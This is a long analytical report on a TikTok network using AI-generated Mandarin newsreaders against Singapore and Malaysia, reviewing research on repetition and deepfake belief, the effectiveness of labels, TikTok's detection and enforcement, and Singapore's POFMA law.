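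*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The g value is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If the standard deviation on a seven-point scale is 1.5 points, the difference is a little over half a point. The estimate includes a correction for small studies, which seem to be published more often when they find an effect.

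For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17, or about a quarter of a point on the same scale, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.34. Headlines are closer than trivia to what the network's presenters read out. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect may be smaller because the look of a social media post puts readers on their guard. If so, TikTok users might have some protection too. Another possible reason they give is that many headline studies used stories participants could judge from what they already knew. Few people know why container ships stop in Singapore, so repetition may help the network's port stories more than it helps the average fake headline.

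Repeating a claim even once can make people more likely to believe it. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, participants read trivia statements up to 27 times and rated their truth a week later. Belief rose with repetition, and the largest increase came at the second encounter. If the videos have the same effect, a viewer who saw the story about Hainan on just two of the 30 accounts would already have had the largest single increase in belief.

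Most of this research was done in Europe and North America. Only one of the 99 articles that Ye and colleagues reviewed reported research in Asia. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* describes experiments in which 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines rated headlines about COVID-19. They judged repeated false headlines more accurate than new ones, by 4.4 per cent in India and 7.0 per cent in the Philippines. Professional content moderators were also susceptible.

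A change in belief may have no effect on what people do. In one experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, more than 500 people saw false headlines about vaccines either once or several times. The average accuracy rating for anti-vaccine headlines was 2.18 after one exposure and 2.56 after several, but repetition did not change people's intentions to get vaccinated. Sharing may be easier to influence than vaccination. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports that people rated repeated statements as more accurate, and links the higher ratings to a greater willingness to share them. A Malaysian who finds the story about discrimination slightly more plausible might vote as before and still forward the clip to a family group.

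### How closely a TikTok feed resembles the laboratory

In some respects, TikTok should produce a stronger effect than the average experiment. The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants simply read or listened, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. People scrolling through TikTok are mostly deciding whether a video is interesting. Asking whether it is true at the first viewing would probably protect them, but some studies suggest that the protection wears off after about two days.

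The exact wording doesn't seem to matter. Reworded statements with the same meaning produced an effect of 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repeats. That difference could easily be due to chance, because only 16 results involved new wording. Rewording the scripts to hide the links between accounts would therefore probably not have reduced the effect of repetition.

Other differences should make the effect weaker on TikTok. Experimenters make sure that participants see the statement again, while a TikTok user may never see a second video about Hainan, or may swipe past it before the presenter reaches the point. The user may also see a news report that contradicts the claim between videos. Repetition also doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. The invented story of Vivian Balakrishnan's plea may be too implausible for repetition to persuade a Singaporean who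 follows the news, though perhaps not a viewer in Vancouver who has never heard of him.

Few of the experiments used anything like a presenter, and only 17 of the review's 366 results involved statements that participants both saw and heard. The average effect for those 17 was 0.32, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.62, so the true effect could be tiny or well above the overall average.

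Saifuddin led a study with material and an audience closer to the network's. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025) reports that researchers showed viral deepfakes to 8,070 people in eight countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. In one, Kim Kardashian appeared to say that she manipulated people online for money. People who had already seen the clip on social media were more likely to believe its claim. The researchers found the same pattern with deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise.

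However, the researchers did not control who had already seen the clips. People had come across them in social media feeds, which are partly based on their interests. Someone who enjoys gossip about Kardashian's dishonesty is more likely to have seen the video and to believe it, even if the earlier viewing had no effect. The study fits the laboratory results, but it can't show on its own that seeing a deepfake twice makes people believe it.

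### Whether viewers trust AI presenters

In the few direct comparisons, viewers believed an AI-generated speaker about as readily as a human one. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky made two versions of a video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to eating meat. An actor performed the script in one version. In the other, AI software generated her performance from a three-minute recording of her telling an unrelated story. The researchers then asked British participants whether Palmer had eaten a burger.

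When given no warning, 49 of the 56 people who watched the AI version (87.5 per cent) believed because of the video that she had. Of the 60 who watched the human version, 50 did (83.3 per cent). These groups are too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction. An earlier experiment with American participants gave a similar result, using a face-swapped video in which a local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. The fake convinced 86.5 per cent of viewers and the original 89.7 per cent.

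The experiment with Carter also shows how much a single viewing can change what people believe. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the group that saw a version with the confession covered by slot machine noise averaged −0.29. Those who heard the confession in the fake video, with no warning, averaged 2.14. The difference of about 2.4 points is several times what repetition usually adds on a seven-point scale.

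The comparison isn't quite fair, because the participants knew nothing about Carter beyond what the video told them. But TikTok users may be in the same position with some of the network's claims. Most Singaporeans have heard plenty about their port from other sources, but few know independently what their foreign minister said in a private meeting. Saifuddin emphasizes repetition, but for claims like that, the larger effect may be that people hear something new and have no reason yet to doubt it.

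In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues used a format closer to the network's. With Synthesia's software, they made what looked like a podcast interview, in which an AI-generated woman accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants. Those who watched the video were much more inclined to think the politician guilty than those who only read about the accident.

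The researchers also gave the woman two accents, expecting British viewers to find her less credible with an Indian accent, but they found her slightly more credible. One possible reason is that people are better at hearing the flaws in a synthetic voice when they know the accent well. If so, a Singaporean might notice the flaws in a synthetic Singaporean voice more easily than in an equally flawed one with a Beijing accent. Nobody seems to have tested this with Mandarin.

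Researchers disagree about whether a fake video persuades people more than the same falsehood in writing. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, describes two sets of experiments in which participants found false messages more vivid and more credible as deepfakes than as text, with or without a photograph. But in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) compared fake political scandals in different formats and found no such advantage for video. Even if video is no more credible, a video about Hainan's customs regime would reach more people on TikTok than a written essay, because people use the app to watch videos.

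### Clips that viewers know are fake

Telling people that a video is fake reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. Clark and Lewandowsky warned some participants, just before showing them a video, that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". They then separately analysed the participants who accepted that the video was fake.

| Experiment | People who had a warning and accepted that the video was fake | Of these, still judged the person guilty because of the video |
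|---|---|---|
| 1: official, bribe | 52 | 54% |
| 2: official, bribe | 47 | 45% |
| 3: influencer, meat | 30 | 50% |

In the first two experiments, only 10 to 12 per cent of the people who could not hear the confession judged Carter guilty for reasons related to the video. The second row includes some people who had received only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

The numbers are small, and the setting may have inflated them. Carter and Palmer were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story they had to interpret, and relied on what it showed even if they knew it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation.

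Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern with larger samples, though they also used an invented case. In their second experiment, a voiceover told some viewers that the witness had convictions for fraud. When viewers got both this information and a deepfake warning, the video still produced about half as much suspicion as it did with a respectable witness and no warning.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians among people who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. These results fit Anthony Tung's remark about the fake Jack Ma videos that detecting a fake is different from rejecting it.

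The problem is probably worse with the network's presenters than with Carter, because a newsreader passes on claims about other things. A confession is worthless as evidence once you know that nobody made it. Discovering that a newsreader is synthetic gives you good reason to distrust the people who made her, but some of what she reports may still be true. Hainan's free trade port, for example, really did open. A viewer who knows that the woman doesn't exist can therefore still reasonably wonder whether Singapore's port is in trouble.

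### What labels do

An "AI-generated" label identifies the presenter as artificial but doesn't show whether the claim is true. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave Americans written arguments about public policy and told some of them that AI had written the message, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. The label did not make the arguments less persuasive, although 92 per cent of participants believed it. This isn't necessarily a mistake by the readers, because a good argument doesn't become worse when a machine writes it.

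*Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), a study from the Canadian policy institute The Dais, tested labels on social media posts with 2,472 Canadian residents. A browser extension rebuilt the feeds from participants' own Facebook accounts, with two AI-generated posts inserted. One group saw these posts without a label, another saw them with a small disclaimer at the top, and a third saw a full-screen warning that covered each post until the person chose to remove it.

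The small disclaimer had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured, and users found it no more informative than no label. The full-screen warning did better only because it kept people from seeing the posts. The share who remembered seeing the first post fell from 46 per cent without a label to 39 per cent with the warning, and for the second post from 67 to 43 per cent. Those who did see the posts were just as likely to think them accurate and to say they would share them, whichever label they had seen.

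In the last comparison, Lockhart and Tessono assigned people to labels at random, but people chose whether to click through the screen. Those who did were probably more curious about the post, or more sympathetic to it, than those who didn't, so the warning may have made some of them more sceptical without this showing in the averages. Still, the study gives little evidence that a full-screen warning persuades viewers to disbelieve what they then watch. It works more by keeping people from watching at all. On TikTok it might deter even more people, since the next video is only a swipe away.

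Results from other studies are more mixed. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) found that people's trust in a label depended on its design, but that labels did not significantly change how often they liked, commented on or shared posts. Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment in which labels reduced belief in AI-generated posts but had little effect on engagement. By contrast, Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, found that concrete warnings reduced engagement with deepfake videos among 317 social media users in China. The study was small, but its participants were closer in language to the network's audience than Canadians on Facebook were.

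Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the labels. Lockhart and Tessono describe research by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who tested nine terms on thousands of people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. People understood "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that the content was misleading. They understood "AI-generated" to describe how the content was made, but the term did not prompt them to consider whether it was true. It would be an accurate label for the network's videos but would not help viewers much.

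Telling people directly whether a claim is true seems to work better. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, telling participants that a statement was false could reverse the effect of repetition, so that familiar falsehoods seemed slightly less true than new statements. Corrections after the first exposure reduced the effect most, whereas labels attached to the statement did not reliably reduce it. The comparison rests on only a handful of results for each method, but it suggests that a short Mandarin video explaining why ships stop in Singapore would do more good than a label on the presenter.

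Even when a video is correctly labelled as AI-generated, its claims may reach other people without the label. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) traces a video in which Mark Carney appeared to announce new rules for cars. The video carried an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it, and the platform eventually removed it, but TikTok influencers went on repeating its claims to their own followers. The influencers were real people, so an AI label would not have applied to their videos.

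Warnings can also damage trust in genuine videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded participants that deepfakes exist, without mentioning the video they were about to watch, the average rating of Carter's guilt after the real confession fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Spearing and colleagues warn that people who get used to seeing labels on some fakes may assume that anything unlabelled is accurate.

### What surveys in Singapore and Malaysia add

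Malaysians appear more likely than Singaporeans to get news from TikTok. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about 40 per cent of Malaysian respondents used the app for news, compared with 22 per cent in Singapore in 2026. Trust in news is also lower in Malaysia, where little more than a third of respondents in 2025 said they trusted most news most of the time, compared with about 45 per cent in Singapore. The surveys cover internet users of all ethnic groups, so the figures for Mandarin speakers could be quite different.

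Singaporeans are more confident in their ability to spot deepfakes than their results justify. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency surveyed 1,050 people in late 2024, and nearly four in five were confident that they could identify a deepfake. When the agency tested them, only one in four could distinguish the deepfakes from the real videos. How poor this result is depends on the number of clips in the test, because someone who guesses has a one in four chance of getting two clips right but only a 1 in 16 chance of getting four right.

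In Saifuddin's study of eight countries, respondents in Singapore were the least likely to be deceived, followed by those in Vietnam and the Philippines, according to NTU Singapore. This is consistent with the agency's test, since Singaporeans may do badly and still do better than people elsewhere. They may also disbelieve a claim about Kim Kardashian because it seems silly, without noticing anything wrong with her face.

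In 2022, well before the network's first known videos, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 67 per cent of people in Singapore and 60 per cent in Malaysia had a favourable view of China. Many viewers would therefore have already agreed with the network's flattering stories about China, and the videos could not have changed those viewers' minds much.

Another survey shows how people could credit a campaign with a change it didn't cause. Each year the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks academics, officials, business people and others whether Southeast Asia should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. Among Malaysian respondents, the share choosing China rose from about 55 per cent in 2023 to 75 per cent in 2024. Many observers attributed the rise to anger at American support for Israel during the war in Gaza.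 If the same rise had happened in 2026, people might have attributed it to the 30 TikTok accounts.

A survey asking people whether they had seen the videos would not, by itself, show whether the videos changed their beliefs. Suppose it found that viewers were twice as likely as others to think Singapore's port was in decline. The videos might have convinced them, but people already pessimistic about Singapore would also have seen more of the videos, because TikTok shows people more of what they already watch. Adjusting for age, education and language would help only if those factors explained the earlier pessimism.

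To test whether the videos change beliefs, researchers would have to choose at random who watches them. They could show several of the network's clips over a week to one group of Mandarin speakers in Singapore and Penang, show another group clips about cooking, and ask everyone about the port two weeks later. They would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.17 found for headlines. Afterwards, they would also have to tell the first group which claims were false.

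### From 3 million views to people

Without an experiment like that, the available figures give only a rough range for how many people repetition affected. In the table below, the 3 million views come from CNA, and the last row uses effect sizes from Ye and colleagues. All other figures in the two columns are assumptions, pessimistic about the network's success in the "Low case" and generous in the "High case".

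| Step | Low case | People or views left | High case | People or views left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total views (CNA) | – | 3,000,000 | – | 3,000,000 |
| Views by people, not software (assumed) | 50% | 1,500,000 | 100% | 3,000,000 |
| Views in Singapore or Malaysia (assumed) | 25% | 375,000 | 80% | 2,400,000 |
| Watched long enough to take in the claim (assumed) | 10% | 37,500 | 50% | 1,200,000 |
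| Viewings of the same claim per person (assumed) | 5 | 7,500 | 2 | 600,000 |
| Moved from doubting the claim to leaning towards it | 7% | about 500 | 18% | about 108,000 |

Calculating the final percentages also requires assuming that viewers' opinions of a claim follow a bell curve, with half of the viewers on each side of the point between "probably false" and "probably true". A shift of 0.17 standard deviations, the effect for headlines, would then move about 7 per cent of viewers across that point, and a shift of 0.47, the effect for passive reading or listening, would move about 18 per cent. Fewer would cross if most viewers initially found the claim far-fetched.

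The result is somewhere between 500 and 108,000 people. The higher figure is about 1 per cent of the ethnic Chinese population of the two countries, and it holds only if every generous assumption is true, including that each person saw the same claim exactly twice. With 3 million views in total, the network could have reached many people or repeated itself often to a few, but it could not have done much of both.

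The calculation leaves out people who believed a claim the first time they heard it. In the high case, up to 1.2 million people could have absorbed one claim once. The experiments with Carter and Palmer suggest that a first viewing can be very persuasive when people know nothing else about the subject, but they don't show what percentage of Singaporeans and Malaysians would believe a claim about their own countries. The table also leaves out people who saw the same stories on YouTube, WeChat or Douyin, for whom a single TikTok video could have been the second or third exposure.

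Measured in multiples, more than half of the gap between the two cases comes from where the viewers were and how long they watched. TikTok shows account holders their viewers' main locations and average watch time, so the people running the 30 accounts could have had a much better estimate than any outside researcher.

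## TikTok's rules, labels and removals

TikTok closed the two sample accounts for deceptive behaviour, but neither TikTok nor CNA appears to have said what happened to the other 28. Thairath Online does not say whether CNA gave TikTok the full list.

If the two accounts were typical, together they had posted about 37 videos and drawn about 200,000 of the 3 million views. TikTok could have looked for more accounts without a list by checking which others had run on the same phones.

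### Which rules the videos broke

A covert influence operation is the most serious breach the network could have committed. Pegum (2024) explains in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* that TikTok's investigators look for evidence that accounts are coordinating, misleading users or TikTok's systems, and trying to manipulate public debate. Coordinating accounts may have the same operator, use the same devices, or work together to spread one narrative.

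The network's identical scripts and shared recordings are good evidence of coordination, though not proof. Using invented presenters could count as misleading users, since TikTok gives fake personas as an example. The last test depends on purpose, and accounts that use politics only to make money don't normally meet it. An outsider who doesn't know the network's motive therefore can't say that it broke this rule.

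Pegum adds that inauthentic behaviour that outsiders can see usually isn't part of a covert influence network, because such networks work harder to hide their links. By that reasoning, the repeated scripts are slight evidence against a political operation. But contractors can be careless even when a client has political aims, and TikTok can generalise only from the networks it has recognised.

The ban on spam is easier to apply because it doesn't require a political aim. TikTok also prohibits using automation to register or run accounts in bulk. Its impersonation rule covers accounts that pose as another real person or organisation, so it would apply if an account copied a real woman's likeness and was presented as hers, but not if the woman was invented. A separate rule bans fake personas "with a demonstrated intent to mislead", which fits an invented newsreader fairly well, at least if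 nothing on the account reveals that she is artificial.

TikTok also requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content. Most of the network's videos would have needed a label, and any of those without one broke this rule regardless of what the presenter said. Thairath Online doesn't mention whether the videos had labels. Labelled videos would still have had to follow TikTok's other rules, which apply whether or not a creator used AI, according to TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*.

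The false claims themselves may have been harder to remove. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) banned misinformation that might cause "significant harm", but excluded commercial harm, reputational harm and simple inaccuracy. The ban applied regardless of intent, according to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*. These rules probably allowed the video about Hainan, because the likely damage was to a port's business. The story about Vivian Balakrishnan's plea mostly harmed a minister's reputation. The videos about ethnic Chinese Malaysians came closer to causing social harm, but their makers could have defended them as opinions about real policies.

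TikTok has since revised its guidelines. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a machine-written summary of the new version, lists a ban on AI-generated content that misleads people on matters of public importance. That ban would cover both the Hainan story and the invented plea. If the summary is accurate, TikTok might allow a video of a real woman telling the Hainan story but remove one of an AI-generated newsreader reading the same script.

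### How TikTok identifies AI-generated video

Many creators label their own videos. For the rest, TikTok relies on Content Credentials, an invisible watermark and automated classifiers.

Content Credentials are records attached to a file that state which tool made it and whether AI was involved. When software that supports the standard exports a video, it creates this record, computes a short code from the video's contents, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If somebody later edits the video, the code no longer matches, and if somebody edits the record, the signature fails. TikTok can read the record when a user uploads the file and add a label automatically.

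The record can be lost because it is separate from the picture. A screen recording doesn't copy it, and many apps drop it when they save a new version. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) acknowledges that such labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. Software on the producer's own computer may never have written a record. TikTok can't treat a missing record as suspicious, because most genuine phone footage doesn't have one either.

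The invisible watermark is in the picture itself, which makes it much harder to lose than an attached record. Watermarking software typically makes changes across many pixels that are too small for a viewer to notice but regular enough for a matching program to find. In November 2025, TikTok planned to add its watermark only to videos it already knew involved AI, namely those made with its own AI tools and uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. The watermark helps when somebody downloads one of those videos and posts it again, but a new clip made with an outside tool and uploaded without credentials would not have one.

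Classifiers can detect generated videos that carry no mark. Developers train them on real and generated videos to pick up statistical differences between the two, and the classifier then scores each new video. Compression during a re-upload can blur the traces it depends on, and a new video generator may leave traces that were absent from its training videos. Footage of a real woman with an altered mouth is also hard to detect because most of the picture is genuine.

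A platform can catch more fakes by lowering the detector score at which it labels a video, but it will then label more real people as AI-generated. If it checked 10 million genuine videos a day and got 1 per cent of them wrong, it would mislabel 100,000 a day, and many of the people affected would complain. TikTok therefore has a reason to label cautiously, which leaves more AI-generated videos unlabelled.

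All three methods could miss the same clip. A producer might animate a newsreader on a home computer and post the video on Douyin, and someone else might then save it, crop it and upload it to TikTok. The video would have no Content Credentials or TikTok watermark, and the classifier would have to assess a copy that two apps had compressed. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI services in China to add visible labels and hidden data, but cropping can remove the label and saving a new copy can remove the data. TikTok would then depend on the uploader to disclose that the video was AI-generated.

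### AI Forensics' study of automated accounts

The most detailed outside study of TikTok's labels comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) studied accounts that use generative AI to mass-produce posts with little human effort to see which ones attract views.

To find the accounts, the researchers set up a TikTok profile in Italy and trained its feed by watching AI-generated posts to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. After three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025, they had identified 383 accounts. They then used a browser to visit 354 of them every day from 13 August to 13 September. Those accounts had 43,798 posts, including 9,898 from the monitoring period, and more than 4.5 billion views.

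About 55 per cent of the AI-generated posts had no label or other disclosure. Only 1.38 per cent had the label that TikTok applies, so creators made nearly all the disclosures. One in ten creators labelled their AI posts consistently, and almost three in ten never labelled them. In 293 posts, hidden data indicated that TikTok's system had wrongly classified the content as not AI-generated.

TikTok labelled at most one in 40 of the posts whose creators hadn't disclosed the AI. It labelled about 600 posts and left about 24,000 with no disclosure of any kind. This is a fairer measure of detection than the 1.38 per cent, whose total includes posts that TikTok had little need to label because their creators already had.

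Even the figure of one in 40 may be too harsh on TikTok. The accounts came from a feed trained to show AI content, and any that TikTok had already removed could not appear there. Some of the most popular posts showed animated animals or food, while TikTok's labelling duty applies only to realistic content. The researchers also identified AI content by eye, which has become less reliable. Still, these errors would have to be enormous for TikTok's true rate to be good.

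By 13 November, 68 of the original 383 accounts in the study had become inaccessible, though the researchers couldn't always tell whether TikTok or the owner had removed them. One account that presented false stories as footage of real events had more than 85 million views by mid-September. It became inaccessible on 17 October, probably because TikTok removed it, but its creator had two other accounts.

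About nine of the 354 accounts had their language set to Chinese. Stanusch and colleagues took this as a sign that material might be moving between Douyin and TikTok. The network that CNA examined posted much less often than the study's active accounts, which averaged at least one post a day, so software that looks for unusually frequent posting could easily miss it.

### Three billion labels

ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026) reproduces TikTok's announcement that it had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated by July 2026. The figure was 1.3 billion in November 2025, so the total grew by about 7 million a day. It includes labels added by creators and labels based on Content Credentials and watermarks. Labelling appears to have grown, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of unlabelled AI-generated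 videos.

Cole's claim that TikTok's systems caught 35 to 45 per cent of AI-generated content in late 2025 has no traceable source, so it is best left out of any assessment of TikTok. TikTok did not give a detection rate in either announcement. The nearest figure is AI Forensics' finding that about 45 per cent of posts had some disclosure, and Cole's range may be a garbled version of it. That figure mostly measures how often creators labelled their own posts, not how well TikTok's software detected AI-generated content.

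TikTok's own figure for removals is much more favourable. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, TikTok says it removed more than 98 per cent of violating videos "proactively", before anyone reported them, in the second half of 2025. The figure covers videos that broke its rules on integrity and authenticity, which include rules on misinformation.

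That percentage can be high even if TikTok misses most violations. Suppose 1,000 videos break the rules. TikTok finds and removes 98 itself, removes two more after complaints and misses the other 900. Its proactive rate is then 98 per cent, because the calculation includes only the 100 videos it removed.

Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), an outside audit, examined what remained on the platform. Researchers collected about 3.3 million posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. Professional fact-checkers examined 500 posts per platform in each country, selected at random with more-viewed posts more likely to be chosen.

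About 25 per cent of the TikTok posts in this view-weighted sample contained misinformation, up from about 20 per cent in the first audit. This was the highest share of any platform, according to findings published by the Social Science Research Council. Science Feedback found that 24 per cent of the misleading TikTok posts contained AI-generated material. That is roughly 120 of the 2,000 TikTok posts, or 6 per cent. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes AI-generated misinformation as "largely unlabelled".

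These percentages apply only to five subjects that attract a lot of misinformation. The fact-checkers also didn't limit themselves to claims harmful enough to break TikTok's rules, so the rules may have allowed some of the misleading posts. The audit covered European countries, and moderation of Mandarin videos could be better or worse. Even so, the audit is a better guide to what viewers encounter than TikTok's proactive rate.

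### Fake accounts and covert networks

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives separate US figures for the second quarter: more than 14 million fake accounts removed and nearly 65 million spam accounts stopped from being created. A network of 30 accounts is tiny by comparison, but the number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of its audience.

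In the Russian article *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (roughly, "A million banned bots a day, and no use at all"), Antipov (2026) makes this point with one of TikTok's own cases. A covert network in Kazakhstan had only six accounts but almost 493,000 followers. Its operators had taken over already popular pages and used them to criticise American foreign policy. Another network, in Germany, used 51 accounts to promote political messages through duplicate pages.

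TikTok has published separate reports on covert networks since 2024. The Boston Globe (2024) reported that the early cases included a network run from China that targeted people in other countries, while most of the others operated from the same country as their audience. In 2024, TikTok disrupted more than 40 new networks and removed over 70,000 accounts under its covert influence rules, according to Pegum. Tens of thousands of those accounts were trying to rebuild networks TikTok had already removed.

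TikTok also shut down three covert networks targeting the Philippines' midterm elections before the 2025 vote, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*. TikTok does not appear to have described the accounts in CNA's investigation as covert networks.

The reports on covert networks list countries, methods, and the number of accounts and followers. Antipov points out that they don't show how many people saw the posts before TikTok acted, or how long each network had gone unnoticed. Those would be the most useful figures for the accounts CNA found. TikTok's rules worked fairly well if it closed an account after two days, but an account that had run since October 2025 would have done most of its damage before it was closed.

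TikTok does better than its competitors in some outside tests. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies information operations, bought fake comments for advertisements on several platforms. None appeared on TikTok, compared with about 25 per cent on X and 21 per cent on YouTube, while Instagram received more than three times the expected number. The centre also found TikTok unusually open about covert networks. But success at blocking purchased comments doesn't show that a platform can recognise a synthetic newsreader.

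### Removals after press reports

The two closures fit a pattern in which TikTok acts after journalists find the accounts. In August 2025, Indicator found 88 accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists to spread frightening falsehoods about kidnapped children. Indicator reported on the accounts it found that year, and TikTok then took down many of them. The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation* describes 20 accounts that used unlabelled AI-generated women to send viewers to explicit websites. TikTok banned those accounts after the BBC drew attention to them.

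The post with AI-generated pictures of Singaporeans missing in the Nepal floods went up on 31 August 2026. The Straits Times wrote about it the next day, and TikTok removed it on 2 September under its rule on edited media and AI-generated content. In two days it had drawn more than 150,000 views, Sun reports, or about 25 times the average for a video in the network.

However, press reports give a biased picture of TikTok's performance. Journalists find accounts that are still online, and an account that TikTok closes within an hour rarely becomes news, so TikTok nearly always seems late in their stories. These reports are better evidence of what gets through than of how often it happens. In the Nepal case, TikTok said a dedicated task force had also removed similar posts.

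In May 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator accused TikTok of failing to act swiftly against AI-generated videos about the king, according to Fortune's *Malaysia slams grossly offensive false menacing and insulting TikTok memes* (2026). In a Malaysiakini investigation into a different kind of harmful AI content, several account administrators claimed they could repost material that TikTok had removed, according to Marketing-Interactive. If the same is true of political videos, closing an account achieves little unless TikTok also blocks copies of its videos.

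### The tools announced in 2026

In July 2026, TikTok announced a test to improve its detection of accounts "dedicated to" AI-generated spam about politics and current events, financial advice or medicine. This seems to match the network's methods more closely. The announcement came in the same month as CNA's investigation, but there's no sign that one led to the other.

The network's subjects would qualify for TikTok's test targeting AI-generated spam accounts in high-risk topics, but its accounts might not. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* notes that TikTok did not explain how it would define such an account, what would happen to one or exactly when the test would begin. An account with 18 videos in nine months may not look like spam on its own, and the scripts it shares with other accounts are a better clue. Search Engine Journal mentions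 a Google paper from June on detecting coordinated groups of accounts that post AI-generated spam, and that approach would suit this network better than judging each account separately.

TikTok also joined the steering committee of the Content Credentials coalition that month. C2PA (2026) announced that the seat lets TikTok help guide the standard's technical development. More cameras and AI tools may eventually support the standard as a result, but people will still be able to avoid it easily by using software without it.

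Another tool lets viewers ask for less AI-generated content in their feeds. TikTok announced it in November 2025 and was still testing it in July 2026. The setting can work only on videos that TikTok has recognised as AI-generated, so viewers who use it could still see the network's presenters in videos that TikTok had not recognised.

The likeness-detection tool of November 2026 lets users find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent, CNA reports. Tools of this kind generally compare faces in videos with pictures of a person who has signed up. An invented presenter has no real counterpart who could sign up, so her makers could use her face on all 30 accounts without triggering a match.

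The tool might not have helped Balakrishnan either. As a politician he should be eligible, but a video in which an invented woman talks about him doesn't necessarily show his face. The tool would be more useful against the fake Jack Ma videos if somebody posted them on TikTok and Ma had signed up.

Searching for repeated speech would be a more promising way to find the network, since half of its accounts used the same audio recordings as other accounts in it. TikTok already checks uploads for copyrighted music, and a similar search could find the same recording in videos with different faces.

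## What Singapore and Malaysia can do and have done

Neither government appears to have responded publicly to CNA's July report or announced an order against any of the 30 accounts. The closest either came was three weeks later, on 4 August, when K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, answered a question from David Hoe, a member of parliament. Hoe had asked whether the law could deal with posts about Indians and with "AI-generated disinformation about Singapore" on non-English platforms. Shanmugam replied that the Online Criminal Harms Act covers AI-generated content in any language, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enforcement of online harms legislation's orders on non-English overseas platforms* (2026). The only orders he mentioned were those over the posts about Indians.

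Singapore's government may have done more than it has announced. Tabla's *No evidence online posts targeting Indian community were coordinated campaign* reports that Goh Pei Ming, the junior home affairs minister, told Parliament that officials track possible coordinated campaigns but do not publish some of the information. Goh also said that more AI-enabled and inauthentic content had reached Singapore in recent years. He spoke on 7 July, six days before CNA published its findings.

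### How a POFMA order works

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) is the obvious law to use against an invented news story. Any minister can start the process without a judge first approving the order. Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) sets two conditions. Someone must have communicated a false statement of fact to at least one user in Singapore, and the minister must believe that an order is in the public interest. The minister then instructs the POFMA Office, part of Singapore's media regulator, to issue the order.

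The story about Vivian Balakrishnan's plea would easily meet both conditions. A reasonable viewer would take it as a report of a real event, but the plea never happened. The story also concerns friendly relations with other countries and public confidence in the government, which are both on the Act's list of public interests.

The Hainan video is a harder case because "about to collapse" is a prediction. A minister would have to argue that viewers took it as a fact about the port's present condition. But the Act also treats a statement as false if it is misleading, even in part or only in its context. This definition could cover the videos that drew a doubtful conclusion from Singapore's investment in China. Critics worry about its breadth because it could equally cover an opposition politician's selective use of a true statistic.

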